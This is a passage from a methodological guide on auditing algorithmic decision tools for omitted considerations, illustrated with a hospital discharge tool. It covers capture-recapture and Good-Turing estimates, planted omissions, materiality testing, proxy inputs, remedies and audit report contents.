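*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compares six estimators on simulated inspections of documents that each contained 30 defects. It covers 48 sets of conditions, with 1,000 inspections for each. The table shows four of these sets, in which each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one.

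| Defects in the document | Typical number found by the pair | Median estimate from Chapman's formula | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 easy, 10 hard | 20 | 22 | 30 |
| 10 easy, 20 hard | 12 | 14 | 30 |
| 30 hard | 5 | 8 | 30 |

The formula worked well when there was little left to find. In the third row, the inspectors mostly found the same easy defects, so their lists overlapped heavily and the document seemed nearly free of defects. Omitted considerations are probably more like this row than the first, because some are obvious once anyone mentions carers and others occur to almost nobody.

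El-Emam and Laitenberger also tested whether the estimates led to the right decision about reinspecting a document. One rule was to repeat any inspection that found less than 57% of the defects, the average for software inspections. In the third row, the pair had found about 41%, but the formula led to the right decision in only 2% of the simulated inspections. Across all the conditions, its decisions were often less than 70% accurate. The researchers still recommend it as the best of the six for two inspectors, partly because it always produces an estimate.

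Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested capture-recapture estimates on real inspections by software professionals at NASA in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. The requirements documents had 15 to 29 known defects, some of them omissions. The researchers grouped the inspectors' individual results into teams of different sizes and compared each estimate with the true number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

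For larger teams, Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it takes the number of items found by only one person, multiplies it by (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of people, and adds the result to the total found. At Seagate, 12 executives named 39 objectives, of which three came from one executive each. The estimated total is 39 + 3 × 11/12, or about 42. The estimate covers only what more executives of the same kind would have added, not what customers or factory workers would have.

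Since the estimates are usually too low, an auditor might scale them up. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report better results after a correction based on past experience. Briand and colleagues found a problem with the simplest correction, which multiplies every estimate by the same factor. If past estimates were typically 20% too low, the auditor would multiply the next one by 1.25, which would make an already correct estimate 25% too high.

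Evidence from everyday use is also scarce. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, concluded that most of the software research had evaluated the estimators and that the field needed experience of applying them. An auditor should therefore treat the estimate as a probable minimum. If it suggests that five considerations are missing, the auditor has good reason to keep searching, and even an estimate of zero is not enough reason to stop.

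### Estimating the chance that the next case raises something new

An auditor who reads complaints or override notes can use a related method, the Good-Turing estimate. It divides the number of reasons that have come up exactly once by the number of cases read. If six reasons appear only once in 200 override notes, there is about a 3% chance that the next note will give a new reason.

If auditors check this figure after every note and stop as soon as it looks low, a lucky run of notes is more likely to end the search early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper limit that remains valid no matter when the tester stops. In a trial on records of AI coding agents, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. A hospital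 with a few hundred override notes may not reach that level of assurance.

The guarantee also depends on recognising failures. Li and colleagues show how to use a cheap, imperfect labeller, such as a language model, but their method requires people to check a random share of the cases, including ones the labeller passed. A reviewer who always files "daughter upset" under "no reason given" will not find the missing consideration by reading more notes.

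### Planting known omissions

A colleague can measure the auditors' skill by hiding some considerations from them. For example, she could describe how another hospital discharges patients, including considerations such as booking an interpreter and checking that the patient's heating works. She could then delete ten of these considerations and ask the auditors what is missing.

Suppose the auditors find six of the ten planted omissions. If they find real omissions at the same rate, the 24 they have found for the discharge tool are 60% of the total, so the total would be 40. Ten planted omissions are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the auditors' success rate runs from 26% to 88%, which puts the total anywhere between 27 and 92. Finding 24 of 40 planted omissions would narrow that range to between 32 and 55.

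The colleague can plant only omissions she has thought of, so the test tends to make auditors look better than they are. Omissions discovered after a real tool came into use are more realistic. For instance, she could give the auditors an early description of the UK liver score and see whether they notice the five-year cap, if they have not already heard of it. Briand and colleagues' test documents were realistic in this way because their defects were real mistakes from the original projects. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argue that researchers must also test such methods on defects that nobody knew about beforehand.

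If the auditor is a language model, the number of planted omissions matters too. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on code with one to nine security flaws per file. In files written in C, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws when each file had one but only 46% when each had nine. Newer models may do better, but a test with a single planted omission could greatly overstate the share of omissions a model would find in a tool that has many.

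### Judging whether an omission matters

The auditor can test whether an omission is material by re-running past decisions with the missing consideration included. For the discharge tool, this takes four steps:

1. Take 1,000 past patients and record which of them went home early.
2. Rank them again by total burden, counting a readmission as 200 hours of unpaid care and adding the hours that relatives would have to give.
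3. Send home the same number of patients as before, and count the patients whose decision changes.
4. Estimate how much better the new decisions are, and put a value on the difference.

Suppose 40 decisions per 1,000 patients change, because 20 patients who went home would have stayed and 20 others would have gone home instead. If a typical swap is like replacing patient A with patient B, it saves the equivalent of 50 hours of care (72 minus 22). At £20 an hour, that is £1,000 per swap, or an average of £500 per changed decision, so the omission costs £20,000 per 1,000 patients.

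The hospital can compare this with the cost of a remedy. If telephoning these patients' relatives would cost £8,000, the calls would be worthwhile as long as they prevented at least 40% of the loss.

The auditor should count changed decisions rather than changed scores, because adding carers' hours could alter every patient's score without changing which patients go home. The auditor should also compare against what staff actually did. If nurses had already kept some of these patients in hospital for their families' sake, the tool's omission did less harm than its ranking suggests.

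The result depends on the weight given to the missing consideration, so the auditor should repeat the calculation with half and double the weight. If the number of changed decisions stays between 30 and 50, the finding is fairly secure. If it ranges from 3 to 90, whoever is responsible for the discharge policy needs to decide on the weight first.

### Where averages fail

An average can hide a rare but grave harm. The table compares three omissions from the discharge tool, using invented figures.

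| Omitted consideration | Decisions changed per 1,000 | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of care that relatives must give | 40 | £500 | £20,000 |
| Signs that someone at home has hurt the patient | 1 | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| Whether the relative has agreed | 30 | £50 | £1,500 |

Carers' hours rank first by total loss. But the second row represents one patient with a serious injury, and few hospitals would put off preventing it because its total is £5,000 lower. Averaged over all 1,000 patients, the loss from the injury is £15 each, which makes it look trivial.

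The auditor might not see such a case. If a harm affects one patient in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including no affected patients. The auditor would need a sample of about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. It is better to look for grave harms directly, by asking safeguarding staff, reading incident reports and constructing test cases.

Rights need separate treatment because a benefit to one person does not cancel a breach of another's rights. If the law requires the hospital to obtain a relative's agreement, the important figure in the third row is the 30 people whom nobody asked. The £50 measures only their inconvenience, and the omission would be unacceptable even if that figure were zero.

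The Ethical Matrix, a method from the auditing firm ORCAA, makes a similar distinction. As MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes it, auditors draw up a table of the people a system affects and their concerns, then judge each risk by how likely it is, how many people it would harm and how badly. They colour a cell red if someone could suffer grave harm or if the system violates a hard constraint, such as a law against discrimination, even if the average benefit elsewhere in the table is high.

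### Why adding an input can make decisions worse

If a hospital finds that its tool ignores carers, giving the tool more data about them will not change its objective. The tool would use the hours a daughter spends caring for a patient only to predict readmission.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show when such an addition does harm. Let *Y* be the outcome that matters, *Y*′ the proxy that the model predicts, and *Z* the new input. Compare cases that are alike in all the existing inputs. If *Z* is positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse, adding *Z* will generally make the model worse at predicting the true outcome. (The simple version of this rule requires the prediction to rise or fall in a straight line with *Z*.)

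Giving the model *Z* changes its squared error in predicting *Y* by *V* − 2*C*, where *V* is the variance of its predictions among otherwise similar cases once it has *Z*, and *C* is the covariance between those predictions and *Y*. Because *V* cannot be negative, the new input helps only if *C* is more than half of *V*. If the predictions move in the wrong direction, *C* is negative and the error grows.

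In the discharge example, the true outcome is the total burden of going home early. Patient A lives with his daughter, while an otherwise identical man lives alone and needs no unpaid care. With a field for living arrangements, the tool puts their risks of readmission at 6% and 9%, so it ranks A first for early discharge. But the true burden is 72 hours for A, as before, and only 18 hours for the other man (0.09 × 200). The tool therefore ranks the two men wrongly every time, even though the field makes its readmission predictions more accurate. Without the field, it would give both men the same risk and be right half the time by chance.

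Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use arrests as their main example. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. He is more likely to be arrested again but less likely to offend again. A model that predicts arrest will therefore rate him as the greater risk if it knows where he lives. The researchers tested this on 25,918 felony cases, but had to simulate true offending because nobody records it. Whether leaving out the neighbourhood helped or hurt depended on the assumptions they made about crime.

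They had better evidence for health care. They used the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released from their study of the US health algorithm, altered to protect patients' privacy. They compared two models that predicted future costs. One used 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race, while the other used only the 128 about current health. They checked which patients had at least three chronic conditions the following year. However many places the programme had, the model with fewer inputs selected more of these high-need patients, and more Black patients.

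More inputs will still usually improve the predictions if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random error. An auditor who suspects a systematic difference can measure the true outcome for a sample of cases, as in the telephone survey of families, and test whether each input helps predict that outcome.

### Choosing a remedy

The hospital has several ways to correct the omission of carers from the discharge tool, and each has side effects.

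| Remedy | In the discharge tool | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change the target | Predict total burden, including relatives' hours | Requires new data, and a wrong weight creates a new error |
| Add a constraint | List nobody whose relative has not agreed | Blocks some discharges that would have gone well |
| Show the item to the user | Display "60 hours of care, daughter not asked" | Staff may stop reading a crowded screen |
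| Send some cases to a person | A nurse reviews patients who need help at night | Takes time, and nurses make mistakes too |
| Narrow the tool's use | Rank only patients who need no help at home | Other patients may wait longer for a decision |
| Withdraw the tool | Return to decisions on the ward round | Loses whatever the tool did well |

A constraint suits a right or a legal duty, because no amount of benefit should justify an exception. Changing the target is usually better for a consideration that the hospital is willing to trade against others, such as hours of care. Doing so removed most of the bias in the US health algorithm. A new target can take months to develop, so the hospital may need to show the omitted consideration to staff in the meantime.

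Some considerations depend on facts that no record contains, such as whether a daughter is frightened of her father. A person has to find these out, but sending every case to a nurse would defeat the purpose of the tool. A simple rule, such as sending only the cases where the patient needs help at night, keeps the number manageable. The hospital should also check the nurses' decisions, since most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

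Narrowing the tool's use works well when the omission affects an identifiable group. In the invented test with pairs of patients, nurses usually agreed with the tool when neither patient had a carer, so the hospital could keep using it for patients without a carer.

An organization should withdraw a tool if it does grave harm and nothing else would prevent that harm soon enough, but it needs another procedure to return to. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US nonprofit, took down a chatbot called Tessa after it gave users harmful diet advice. That same month, the association closed the helpline it had intended Tessa to replace, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before. A hospital should keep its old procedure in working order until it has audited the tool that replaces it.

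Before the hospital adopts a remedy, the auditor should re-run the 1,000 cases with it in place and check every row of the gap table again. A rule that protects carers might leave so many beds full that patients wait for hours in the emergency department. If so, the hospital may need to pair the rule with more home nursing, or revise the objective in stages while monitoring the results.

### What the audit report should contain

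The report should let someone who was not involved see what the auditor examined, what remains wrong and who decided to leave it that way. For the discharge tool, the main entries might look like this:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The version in use on six medical wards in March; surgical wards excluded |
| Sources asked | Twelve panel members, listed by role; 500 families; the manual, procurement papers and override notes |
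| Gaps found | Each gap with its evidence, the number of decisions it changes and the worst likely case |
| Gaps accepted | Emergency waiting times, because staff see them on another screen; accepted by the medical director on 4 May |
| Estimated remainder | 24 considerations found; about 29 in total from comparing lists and 40 from planted omissions; both figures probably too low |
| Next audit | When the supplier changes the model or managers raise the daily quota, and within 12 months in any case |

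The list of sources should include people who declined to take part and people the auditor could not reach. A reader who sees that no carers of patients with dementia took part, for example, will know where to look for further gaps.

Someone with authority over the discharge policy, not the auditor, should decide whether to accept a gap. That person should sign the decision and give a reason. If nobody will sign, the report should show the gap as still open.

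A good report can still have no effect. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with the work of regulators, journalists, law firms and others, and found that only some audits led to results such as a redesign, a recall or a change of policy. Each gap in the report should therefore have a named person responsible for fixing it, a deadline, and a date when the auditor will check the fix.

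A new audit should follow any event that somebody will notice and that leaves a record, such as a new software version, a higher quota or a cut to home nursing. "When circumstances change" is too vague a trigger. A complaint that fits no row of the gap table should also trigger one, since it may be the first sign of a consideration that both the panel and the auditor missed.
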